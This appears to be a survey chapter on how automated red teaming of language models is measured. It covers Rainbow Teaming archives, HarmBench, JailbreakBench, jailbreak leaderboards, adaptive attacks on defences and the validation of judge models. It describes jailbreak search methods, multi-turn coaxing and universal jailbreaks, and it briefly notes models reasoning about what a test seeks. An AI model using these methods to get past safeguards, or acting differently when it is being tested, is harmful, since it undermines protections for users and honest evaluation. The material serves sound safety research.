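Eight of the nine cells hold a prompt, so coverage is 89%. Only five hold a working attack, so the success rate across the grid is 56%. A search that found 500 working prompts for fraud in style A, and nothing else, would cover 11% of the grid.

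Samvelyan and colleagues define coverage as the share of cells that aren't empty. They report it for a related task, which is to find trivia questions that the target gets wrong. Their method filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% for a version that wrote every question from scratch. Some of the filled cells may hold questions that the target answered correctly, because the program stores even an unsuccessful question in an empty cell as a starting point for later attempts.

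In the safety experiments, the researchers reported the share of the 100 stored prompts that drew an unsafe reply. GPT-4 judged this share to be about 92% for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These rates cover only the prompts that each search kept. Each search ran for 2,000 rounds of at least 16 prompts, so it selected the 100 from at least 32,000 rewrites. The 92% means that the search found a working attack for nearly every cell when it had hundreds of tries at each. It is weak evidence of how often a single try works.

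The labels also contain errors. In a sample of 100 replies, four of the researchers labeled an average of 70% as unsafe, while GPT-4 labeled 66% and Llama Guard 77%. For a cybersecurity version of the archive, the automatic scorer counted every prompt as a success against all four targets, while human experts counted 80% to 94%.

### Retraining on the archive

The researchers then built 15 archives of attack prompts against Llama 2 7B to train it to resist such attacks. They paired the 1,200 prompts from 12 of the archives with safe refusals and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. On the 300 prompts from the other three archives, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, or about one prompt. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point.

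When they reran the whole search on the retrained model, it ended with a success rate of 39%. The 0.3% measures resistance to a static test set that came from the same search, on the same grid, as the training data, while the 39% reflects what an attacker could find by adapting to the repaired model. Publishing only the 0.3% figure would make the repair look much more complete than it was. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) raises the same concern, that success rates alone make it hard to distinguish a broad improvement in security from overfitting to a known set of tests.

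*Auto-RT* (2025) uses this kind of repeat search to measure how varied an attacker's strategies are. It builds defences against the strategies the attacker used in the first round, then measures how often the attacker still succeeds. An attacker that only reworded one strategy would score badly. The score also depends on the defence, so it can rank attackers only if the defences they face are equally good.

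### What a full grid covers

A coverage-guided fuzzer counts parts of a program that exist whether or not anyone tests it. In Rainbow Teaming, people chose the grid's rows and columns, and Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed categories as a limitation. A risk missing from the grid can't show up as a gap. The coverage percentage also depends on how finely people divide the grid. If the tester in the invented example adds a fourth risk, coverage falls from 89% to 67% even though the prompts stay the same.

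A prompt may also not fit the cell it fills. The program chooses a cell, requests a prompt to fit it, and stores the result without a classifier checking the match. Llama Guard partly checks the risk category afterwards, counting a success only if the reply violates the cell's own category, but nothing checks the style. The categories also overlap. When the researchers turned off the filter for similar wording, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, and Self-BLEU, which measures similarity among the prompts on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search was reusing effective prompts in several cells, so a full grid could contain far fewer than 100 different attacks.

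*RainbowPlus* (2025) summarises later versions of the archive, which added a way to rank prompts or a memory of earlier prompts. Other researchers have worked on the measures.

*AutoPI* (2026), which tests prompt injection against AI agents, addresses the labelling problem. It measures the share of techniques in a taxonomy that produced at least one success. It labels each successful attack after the run from its text alone, so the attack is credited for the technique it shows rather than the one the attacker intended. The method uses the same taxonomy to build attacks and to score them. The paper acknowledges that this may be circular and adds a measure that uses no taxonomy as a check. It also compares attackers at equal numbers of successes, because an attacker with more successes tends to cover more techniques by chance.

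Coverage also doesn't measure how evenly the successful attacks are spread across categories. If one search finds 25 in each of four categories, and another finds 97 in one category and one in each of the other three, both cover all four. *ASPIRE* (2026) reports the Gini–Simpson index, which in its usual form is the chance that two successful attacks picked at random belong to different categories. That chance is 75% for the first search and 6% for the second. *ASPIRE* also reports entropy, which is more sensitive to missing rare categories.

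Other measures of variety don't use categories. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that prompts can be far apart in a model's numerical representation of meaning and still not vary in style or risk. Self-BLEU, which measures shared wording, is even cruder, but *PersonaTeaming* (2026) keeps it as its main measure of variety so that its results can be compared with earlier research. That is a good reason for one paper to use a weak measure, but it also helps keep the measure in use.

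None of these measures estimates how much the search has missed. Good–Turing estimation, a statistical method from 1953, does this for random samples. If 12 of 200 failures are each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 12 in 200, or 6%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to machine-learning systems in use, to estimate how often they will encounter conditions for which they have too little data. Applying it to red teaming would be harder, because an adaptive search doesn't sample at random, and somebody still has to decide which failures count as the same kind.

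### Letting the search form its own groups

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) tests a search that groups similar prompts into "species" as it runs, rather than placing them in a grid, and uses the species to decide which prompts to alter next. The researchers measured similarity either by comparing sentence vectors or by asking a model whether each prompt implied the other. They formed groups either around a leading prompt or through chains of close neighbours. They ran each configuration ten times against Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 prompts per run. OpenAI's moderation tool scored the replies from 0 to 1, with a deduction for refusals.

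| Similarity | Grouping | Species at the end (median) | Score of the 50 best prompts (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence vectors | Around a leader | 89 | 0.69 |
| Sentence vectors | Chains | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication | Around a leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication | Chains | 2 | 0.80 |
| None | No species | – | 0.60 |

The configuration with two species tied for the highest score. Chains can join unrelated prompts, because the first prompt may resemble the second and the second may resemble the third, even if the first and third have nothing in common. In an earlier check on 3,139 stored prompts, 81% of the prompts this configuration had grouped were off their species' topic, compared with 2% for chains based on sentence vectors.

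The two configurations that scored 0.80 also differed in how many topics their high-scoring prompts covered. With sentence vectors, 21 species had a best prompt scoring above 0.9, and they covered 20 topics. With implication, 70 prompts outside any species scored that high, but they covered only seven topics, and 34 of them came from a single starting prompt.

Variety among the 50 best prompts fell during the search in every configuration, which shows that a search can keep many species while its best prompts become less varied. Shelar and Desell recommend reporting scores, species, variety and topics together. They caution that ten runs were too few to show that chains score higher than leaders. The experiment used one target and one set of starting prompts, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

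### What the search leaves behind

A finished archive can serve as a static test set, already sorted by risk and style. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the prompts from their archive on other models to see whether the attacks transferred. The table shows some of their results, as the percentage of prompts for which Llama Guard rated at least one of four replies unsafe.

| Model the search attacked | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o |
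|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95 | 57 | 48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 90 | 66 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3 | 16 | 41 |

Llama 2 and Llama 3 each fail far more often on the archive from the search that attacked them, so neither archive can fairly rank the two. GPT-4o avoids this problem because none of the searches attacked it, but its failure rate still ranges from 12% to 66% across the four archives. All four came from the same method and the same grid, with every cell available to fill. Anyone who reuses one as a test needs to know which model the search attacked.

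## Standardised comparisons and the merging with benchmarks

Researchers can avoid the bias of reused attacks by running a new search against every model. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to make red-teaming results comparable by fixing the goals and scoring, while each attack method still generated its own test cases.

A review of ten papers on automated red teaming found at least nine ways of measuring success. The papers also rarely compared the same attacks, so nobody could tell which attack was strongest.

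One easily overlooked difference between papers was the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) after which testers cut off a model's reply. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing this cut-off could shift the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30%. This was probably because earlier papers often scored replies by searching for particular phrases, such as stock refusals, and a longer reply has more room for one. They concluded that comparisons between papers with different cut-offs were close to meaningless.

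### How HarmBench works

HarmBench has 510 attack goals, which the researchers call behaviours. A test runs in three steps:

1. *Write test cases.* An attack method receives the behaviours and writes one or more test cases for each.
2. *Collect replies.* The target model answers each test case with up to 512 tokens. It always picks the most probable next token, so the same test case draws the same reply every time.
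3. *Score the replies.* A classifier compares each reply with the behaviour and returns 1 for a success or 0 for a failure.

For N test cases aimed at behaviour y, the success rate is

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where f(xᵢ) is the target's reply to test case i and c is the classifier's label. Since this is an average over test cases, a method that succeeds once in five tries scores 20%. Best-of-five scoring would count the same goal as achieved.

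Researchers can swap attack methods without changing anything else. The first comparison covered 18, including the zero-shot and few-shot generation of Perez and colleagues, several searches that use the target model's internal calculations, a collection of human-written jailbreaks, and a baseline that simply asks for the harmful output.

The behaviours consist of 200 self-contained requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 requests with a passage of background material and 110 requests with an image. The researchers had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, then wrote requests that would break laws or widely held norms. They removed or changed requests that many people would have an innocent reason to make.

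HarmBench also aimed to include some requests that a search engine couldn't satisfy. One researcher tried to satisfy 20 requests from each of three collections with ten minutes of Google searching, and succeeded with 55% and 50% of those from two older collections but none of the HarmBench requests that came with background material. The samples were small, but the results suggest that about half of the older test requests asked for something already easy to find.

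The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model to serve as the classifier. It counts a reply as a success if the target clearly tried to do what the behaviour describes, even if the attempt fails, for example by producing code that doesn't run. The researchers chose this standard to separate a model's willingness from its skill, so the result is weak evidence of how much a reply would help a criminal.

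For copyright, HarmBench instead uses a program that checks the reply for protected text by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a text. This let the researchers publish the check without publishing the books and lyrics. A target fails only if it reproduces the text, so a model that tries but misremembers passes. Success rates for copyright were lower than for the other behaviours and rose for the largest models, which the researchers attribute to smaller models being unable to recall the text. An overall HarmBench score therefore combines willingness to comply on some behaviours with ability to reproduce text on others.

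HarmBench needed a classifier that was hard to game, because both attackers and defenders would try to improve their scores. It tested candidates on replies that begin with a refusal and then comply, on harmless paragraphs, and on replies that carry out a different harmful request from the one being scored. Many classifiers from earlier papers did badly. HarmBench also sets aside 100 behaviours for development and asks people not to tune attacks or defences on the other 410, but the collection is public, so the rule depends on people following it.

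### What the first comparison found

Mazeika and colleagues ran the attacks on 33 models, 24 of them open and nine closed. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model did badly against at least one attack. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, when Llama 2 was among the hardest to attack, so the individual scores are out of date.

HarmBench found that size made no difference to robustness within model families between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Robustness differed greatly between families, which suggests that training matters more than size. Anthropic reported in 2022 that larger models were harder to red team if they had been trained with human feedback. Both findings about size could be right, since Anthropic's attackers were people and HarmBench's were mostly programs.

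HarmBench ranks models by the average success rate of its attacks against them, so the ranking depends on which attacks it includes. Suppose one model fails 10% of the time against attack P and 50% against attack Q, while another fails 30% of the time against both. Their averages are equal. Adding a close variant of Q that works equally well raises the first model's average to 37% and leaves the second's at 30%. Three of HarmBench's 18 attacks are variants of one search method.

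The researchers also used that search method to train a model to resist attacks. The method uses the target's internal calculations to adjust a piece of text, step by step, until a compliant reply becomes more likely. They trained the model against 180 test cases that the search kept updating as the model changed. Afterwards the attack succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 30.2% for Llama 2 13B. The improvement was smaller against attacks that work differently.

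### Later standard tests for jailbreaks

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach in *JailbreakBench*, with 100 harmful goals and 100 harmless counterparts to catch models that refuse too much. They ask attackers to submit the prompts behind their results to a public repository, so that others can check a claimed success rate. However, the repository is also a static test set that any developer can train on.

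MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared benchmarks, built a jailbreak test on top of AILuminate, its general safety benchmark. The test first grades a model's safety on ordinary hazardous prompts, then applies widely known jailbreak attacks and reports the drop in performance as a "Resilience Gap", overall and for each type of hazard. The gap helps distinguish a model that gets a poor grade with or without the attacks from one whose good grade falls sharply under them.

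MLCommons listed the test in June 2026 as version 0.5, a draft release. It withholds the models' names on the results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, so the release is a trial of the method and buyers can't use it to choose between products.

These three projects package attacks with fixed goals and a fixed scoring rule. Red teaming and benchmarking have also merged in other ways: people reuse records of old red-teaming exercises as tests, companies call a fixed list of prompts red teaming, and researchers train models to improve their benchmark scores.

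### Old attacks as a new test

In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues assembled five safety benchmarks at Stanford and ran them on 24 prominent models. One of the five consists of the 38,961 attacks that crowdworkers wrote for Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming project. Language models score the replies for harmfulness.

Kaiyom and colleagues wanted comparable results. Of the 24 models, 13 had no published result on any of the five tests, from either the developer or the test's creators. Only three had a full result on Anthropic's attacks, all of them Anthropic's own models. Kaiyom and colleagues also cite a survey which found that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but only 12 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. With so many benchmarks to choose from, a developer can easily report the ones on which its model does well.

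Reusing the attacks gives all 24 models the same questions, but it is no longer red teaming, because the attacks can't adapt to a model's replies. The crowdworkers could read a refusal and try something else. They were also attacking Anthropic's 2022 models, and developers have had access to the attacks since then. A good score shows that a model can handle the kinds of attacks crowdworkers tried in 2022, which is worth checking but easy to overrate.

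HELM Safety also includes HarmBench, which it lists as 321 unsafe prompts. HarmBench was designed for attack methods to write new test cases for each target model, so a benchmark built around a search can still end up being used as a list of prompts.

In 2026, the mobile-industry body GSMA and the data-science platform Zindi held a public competition to attack language models in Swahili, Hausa and other African languages. According to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*, participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts, and about a tenth of them passed validation and became a public benchmark. The organisers haven't published results for any model. The benchmark is probably most valuable for its languages, since most safety tests are in English.

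OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the same conversion as a regular part of the company's work. OpenAI gives AI agents a large computing budget to look for ways a model might misbehave. These auditor agents change the task or its surroundings, observe the model and adapt their next attempt. If they expose a gap in the company's existing tests, staff confirm the finding and build a static test for it that they can run on later models. Static tests are well suited to tracking faults that are already known.

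### Prompt lists presented as red teaming

In November 2026, Scale AI, which tests models for AI developers, published *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026). The guide's example is a test that the company ran on six models in September. People wrote 1,849 single-message prompts covering eight kinds of cyberattack capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A judge model counted a reply as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

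The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, produced violations on 44% of the prompts (about 814). Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1% (at most 18 prompts each).

Under the Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy, this evaluation is closer to a benchmark than to red teaming, which makes it more useful for comparing models. All six models faced the same prompts and the same judge, so the gap between 44% and 1% is hard to attribute to differences in testing. The results are weaker evidence of how the models would handle an attacker who tries again after a refusal.

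Oathout and colleagues recommend a more demanding test, in which the model works as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, and cybersecurity experts judge whether the result is dangerous. They also score whole conversations, because an attacker can split a job into parts that each look harmless. Graders rate the user's request before they see the reply, then rate how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, and combine the two ratings into a severity level. The published percentages include none of this. They don't show how severe the violations were, or whether the two models under 1% also refuse to help the developers and defenders who, by Scale's account, make up most of the people asking such questions.

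Scale AI's earlier benchmark, *Fortress*, measures over-refusal directly. It pairs each of more than 1,000 expert-written adversarial prompts with a harmless counterpart. It ranks models by a risk score and reports the over-refusal score alongside it.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) goes further and combines several evaluations into a single score, the Safety Index. The company, which publishes comparisons of AI models, launched the index in December 2026 with 56 models. The index combines four public evaluations, one of them based on Fortress, with the company's own test of whether models keep refusing harmful requests under common adversarial techniques. The score averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals.

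A combined score stops a model from winning by refusing everything, but it can hide large differences. If refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones scores 89. A model that refuses 90% and answers 88% gets the same score, although it fails to refuse ten times as many harmful requests.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own services and open-weight models without a separate safety filter. This is realistic, since a person who downloads a model can leave the filter off, but part of any gap between the two groups may come from the closed models' filters rather than from the models themselves.

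### Benchmark scores as training targets

Once a test has a stable score, people can train a model to improve that score. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, describes AI agents that do this with little human help. The agents run on Claude Opus 4.8 and look for training methods that reduce one fault at a time, such as deception or giving in to jailbreaks. Each method gets about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and the agents see the scores before they propose the next one.

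The agents work on three to five benchmarks per fault. The researchers score the new model on each benchmark by the fraction it closes of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. They then combine these fractions using the geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. If a model closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't do well by concentrating on the easy benchmarks.

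The agents could have raised the scores without making the model any safer, so the researchers hid the test questions from them and kept one whole benchmark secret. For all ten faults, the best method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. It also did better on almost every comparison in Petri, an automated audit that probes a model over conversations of up to five turns. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

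These results are encouraging for using benchmarks this way, but most of the target models were small, and another AI system ran the audits. The benchmarks that the agents optimised for also stop being independent evidence about the finished model. A developer who used this method would need to publish results from tests that had no part in training, and to keep replacing those tests as they became targets too.

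### The dispute over a common score

Anthropic argued for standardisation in the Frontier Model Forum's 2023 brief, where it called red teaming "more art than science". It wanted a repeatable process, mainly so that people could compare models. A single developer also needs repeatability, because if two exercises on the same model can produce different results when one team is more inventive, the developer can't tell whether a fix has worked.

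Microsoft's red team took the opposite position in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which includes the lesson that red teaming is not safety benchmarking. A benchmark measures harms that people had already defined when they wrote it. A model with new abilities may cause harms that nobody has defined yet, and the same reply can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Testers have to look at the product and its users to find these harms.

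This is a strong argument against replacing red teaming with a benchmark, but a weaker one against running both. Microsoft uses red-team findings as seeds for measurement, which suggests that the company sees a place for each. Reporting a single percentage for both is a problem because readers may take a low score on known harms to mean that testers looked for unknown ones and found none.

Security researchers at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) raised a broader objection in a May 2026 paper, *No Security Meter for AI*. In the press release from BIML (2026), co-author Gary McGraw recalls that people in the late 1990s treated penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a system, as a security meter. He calls it a "badness-ometer" because it can show that a system is bad but never that it is good. He considers benchmark scores for AI security even worse, partly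 because publishing a benchmark tends to contaminate it. The institute recommends using benchmarks only to compare models on specific tasks and never as security ratings.

McGraw's point about penetration testing also applies to red teaming, and Karger and Schell had said much the same about tiger teams in 1974. It limits what anyone can conclude from a good result in either free-form or standardised testing, so it isn't a reason to favour free-form testing.

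### Do static scores overstate safety?

Many critics of fixed tests believe that these tests make models look safer than they are. This is probably true of tests made up of plain harmful requests. MLCommons reports that all 39 models in its jailbreak trial scored worse under attack than on the ordinary safety test. But those attacks were also fixed and publicly known, so the trial did not measure how much worse the models would score against an attacker who adapts.

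*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Samvelyan and colleagues had seen a milder version of this when they reran their search on the retrained Llama 2 model.

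Those differences are large, and they all go in the direction the critics expect. But skilled researchers had plenty of time to attack the defences, so the results describe the worst case better than the typical one.

Results for commercial models are less uniform. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested attacks on 15 models in 2026, using both single messages and longer conversations. The success rates of the two methods differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight models. Longer conversations worked much better against some models, including Gemini 3 Pro. Against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, single messages succeeded 34% of the time and conversations 8%, the lowest conversation rate in Cisco (2026).

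The two tests of Nova must have differed in more than the number of messages, probably in the attacks or the goals. An attacker who can hold a conversation can also stop after one message, so the best conversational attacker should do at least as well as the best single-message one. The Nova result therefore can't mean that conversations make the model safe. Cisco's comparison is good evidence that a single-message score doesn't predict the result of a different test, but poor evidence for a general rule about how much single-message tests understate the risk.

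OpenAI found a gap in the other direction when it compared test results with real use. Models that do a lot of what OpenAI calls metagaming, which involves reasoning about what a test is looking for, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. OpenAI had expected them to behave better in tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test ranked them fairly well even though it got the rate at which they respected warnings wrong.

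This test measured whether models heed warnings during ordinary work, with no attacker involved, so it doesn't contradict Nasr and colleagues. A static score can underestimate how often a model fails against a determined attacker and overestimate how often it fails in ordinary use, and no standard correction would convert it into either rate.

### Testing conversations instead of single prompts

By November 2026, Anthropic's complaint had shifted from too little standardisation to badly designed standard tests. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests somebody built, so the claim can't be more reliable than those tests.

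Anthropic criticises single-prompt tests, arguing that people usually coax harmful information out of a model bit by bit. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as saying that a model that handles the opening message properly "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user and respond to what the tested model says. According to Business Standard, it fails a model that replies inappropriately at any point in the conversation.

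This scoring rule makes sense for serious harms, since a later refusal doesn't take back dangerous information. But it makes the score depend on the length of the conversation. If a model has a 2% chance of a bad reply at each turn, independently of the others, it fails about 10% of five-turn conversations and 18% of ten-turn ones. Two developers who follow the same advice but use conversations of different lengths would get different failure rates even if their models were equally safe.

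In some tests, a simulated user reacts to the target and another model grades the outcome. Anthropic calls this an evaluation, though it is very close to the loop that Perez and colleagues called red teaming in 2022. The main difference is that in an evaluation the tester decides in advance which behaviour to measure and repeats the conversation enough times to estimate a rate.

Anthropic's other main criticism is of the refusal rate. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score highly on a test that counts refusals, yet it would fail a user who needs support. Artificial Analysis tries to avoid this problem by limiting its index to harms with no legitimate use, where refusing is the right response. But its current topics include self-harm, and counting refusals would probably give a curt refusal the same score as one that directs the user to help.

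Business Standard adds that Anthropic wants new and varied test data, in case a model has seen the old questions in training. Changing the test data makes results harder to compare over time, and so does a simulated user who says something different in each run. Ryan reports a partial remedy from the same post, which is to publish the statistical uncertainty and exact test configuration so that others can reproduce the result.

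### Fixing the search or the severity scale

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, standardises the search for attacks. Its AI Security Leaderboard, announced in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), ranks models by how much it costs to find a "universal jailbreak", which FAR.AI defines as an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. The researchers collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques, then ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided combinations of them against each of four models.

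| Model | From random search | From expert-guided search | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Cost is easier to relate to a threat model than a success rate, because it helps indicate who could afford the attack. The last two figures are lower limits, since the search ended without finding anything. FAR.AI describes its accompanying standard as a floor and says that meeting it doesn't make a model secure.

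The table also shows how much the result depends on the attacker. With half as many attempts, the experts found about six times as many universal jailbreaks as random search on Grok and about 13 times as many on Gemini. Another laboratory with the same toolkit but less skilled staff could report a much higher cost for the same model. Random search is easier to repeat exactly, but on its own it would make both models look harder to break than they are.

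The Frontier Model Forum has proposed standardising the description of each finding instead. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft that rates a jailbreak from zero to three on four questions: how much capability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of cyberattack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Capability matters most, because a jailbreak adds little risk if it provides only what other tools already offer. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

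Ratings like these would let a red team report one serious discovery without converting it into a percentage, and would let different developers agree on what to fix first. They would be less useful for tracking progress over several years, because the Forum measures capability against the models and tools available at the time. The same jailbreak could be rated three in 2026 and zero in 2028 even if nobody had fixed the model.

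## Tests of judge models against human labels

To check how accurately a classifier or judge model labels replies, researchers have people label some of the same replies and compare the results.

### Validating a judge

A full check has four steps:

1. *Sample.* Collect replies from the attacks and target models that the judge will have to score, with enough real failures among them to test whether the judge finds them.
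2. *Label.* Ask several people to label each reply separately, using the same written instructions.
3. *Measure human agreement.* Work out how often the people agree with one another.
4. *Compare.* Combine the human labels into one reference label per reply, such as the majority verdict, and see how often the judge matches it. Nobody should have used these replies to train the judge or refine its instructions.

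How often people agree with each other shows how closely a judge can be expected to match their labels. If two people agree on 80% of replies, a judge that matches each of them 80% of the time does about as well as a third person would. The people who labelled Casper and colleagues' true and false statements often disagreed, and with that much disagreement any judge will often contradict one of them.

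The simplest measure of a judge is accuracy, the share of replies on which it matches the reference label. Accuracy is misleading when failures are rare. Take an invented sample of 1,000 replies with 20 real failures:

| | Judge says failure | Judge says harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say failure | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| People say harmless | 8 | 972 | 980 |
| Total | 16 | 984 | 1,000 |

The judge labels 980 of the 1,000 replies correctly, so its accuracy is 98%, the same as that of a program that calls every reply harmless. It misses 12 of the 20 harmful replies, and half of the replies it flags are harmless.

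F1 ignores the 972 easy cases. It combines precision, the share of flagged replies that are real failures, with recall, another name for the true positive rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here precision is 8/16, or 50%, and recall is 8/20, or 40%, so F1 is 0.44.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

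If the judge and the people had assigned their labels at random, each at their usual rate, both labels would have been "failure" 0.02 × 0.016 of the time and "harmless" 0.98 × 0.984 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 96.5%, and kappa is 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The program that calls everything harmless gets 0. Kappa can also measure agreement between two people, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups.

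A judge's F1 score depends on the share of replies that are failures. A judge with a true positive rate of 96% and a false positive rate of 4% has an F1 of 0.96 when half the replies are failures, but only 0.49 when 2% are. A score from a balanced test set can therefore greatly overstate how well the judge will do on a robust target, which rarely fails.

### From refusal phrases to rubrics

The oldest jailbreak scorers search each reply for stock refusal phrases and count it as a success if they find none. This takes almost no compute, but it doesn't distinguish an answer from an off-topic reply.

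Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests and scored the results in three ways. Refusal-phrase matching counted one family of attacks as successful in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%), while a judge model with a rubric for whether the reply was of any use counted four (2.7%). The researchers then read the 50 replies that a scoring model had picked out for Vicuna, one of the targets, and found that 31 just restated the request.

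Fine-tuned classifiers can do very well on replies like those in their training data, as the small one in GPTFuzzer did, but they are less dependable on other replies. The fine-tuned classifier that Nguyen and colleagues used scored the family of attacks with restated requests at 62.7%. It scored another family at 0%, though that family scored 37.3% with the rubric.

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, found that five models fine-tuned for judging or filtering each did worse on average than Qwen2.5 7B, a small general-purpose model. But the filters weren't built for some of the tasks, such as spotting text that could damage a brand, and the best filter, Granite 3 Guardian, beat the general model on four of six kinds of undesired content. A filter is a reasonable choice of judge if its built-in definition of harm matches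 the tester's.

Some early prompted judges checked only whether the target had refused, as refusal-phrase matching does, but relied less on exact wording. Others rated how harmful the reply was or checked whether it broke a policy. Rubrics that score usefulness came later, after researchers had closely examined some of the replies reported as successes.

### StrongREJECT and the empty successes

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published attack with a claimed success rate of 43% against GPT-4. The original paper printed the beginning of a reply that seemed to give dangerous instructions. The replies they got began similarly, but none contained anything an attacker could use.

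They built a scorer that would give such replies no credit. A judge model answers three questions about each reply: whether the target refused, how specific the reply is and how convincing it is. The last two answers are ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

If a reply is rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness, the ratings are rescaled to 0.75 and 0.25, and the reply scores their average, 0.5. Refusals and replies with the lowest rating on both qualities score 0. The judge is also instructed to treat a reply with no helpful specifics as a refusal. Souly and colleagues chose these two qualities from a list of ten because they best predicted the researchers' own scores for replies to 15 prompts.

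To test the scorer, the researchers hired five people to rate replies to 60 harmful prompts altered with 17 jailbreaks. The raters imagined having the harmful goal and rated how much each reply would help, from 1 to 5. The researchers took the median of the five ratings for each reply. Few of the jailbreaks worked on the three ordinary target models, so they added Dolphin, a model whose makers had trained away its safeguards. They stopped after spending $2,500, with 1,361 replies rated.

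The table compares nine automated scorers with those ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. A positive bias means the scorer overstates how well the attacks worked. The last column shows how closely each scorer's ranking of the 17 jailbreaks used on GPT-3.5 Turbo matches the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

| Scorer | Bias | Average error | Average error where people rated above 0 | Match with human ranking |
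|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | +0.48 | 0.58 | 0.37 | −0.39 |
| Judge asked whether the target refused | +0.35 | 0.41 | 0.25 | −0.29 |
| Judge asked about one category of harm | +0.23 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Judge asked how harmful the reply is | +0.21 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Judge asked whether the reply breaks guidelines | +0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | 0.20 | 0.76 | −0.10 |
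| HarmBench's classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned version | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

The two scorers that look only for refusals did worst. They tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, so picking the most dangerous attack at random would have worked better than relying on their scores.

The moderation tool's average error is misleading in the same way as the 98% accuracy in the invented example. It is about as low as that of the best older judge, but on replies that people considered at all harmful, the tool's error is 0.76. The averages imply that people rated only about a quarter of the replies above zero, so a scorer could get a fairly low average error by giving nearly every reply a low score.

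The comparison favours the rubric in one respect. The human raters were told to grade usefulness to an attacker, which is what the rubric measures, while several of its rivals were built to detect refusals or policy violations. A developer who regards any compliance as a failure would count even an inept attempt to help with a crime. By that standard, the older judges' "overstatement" would partly be a difference of definition. HarmBench's classifier, which also counts failed attempts, still came close to the human ratings, with an average error of 0.090 against the rubric's 0.077 and overlapping margins of error.

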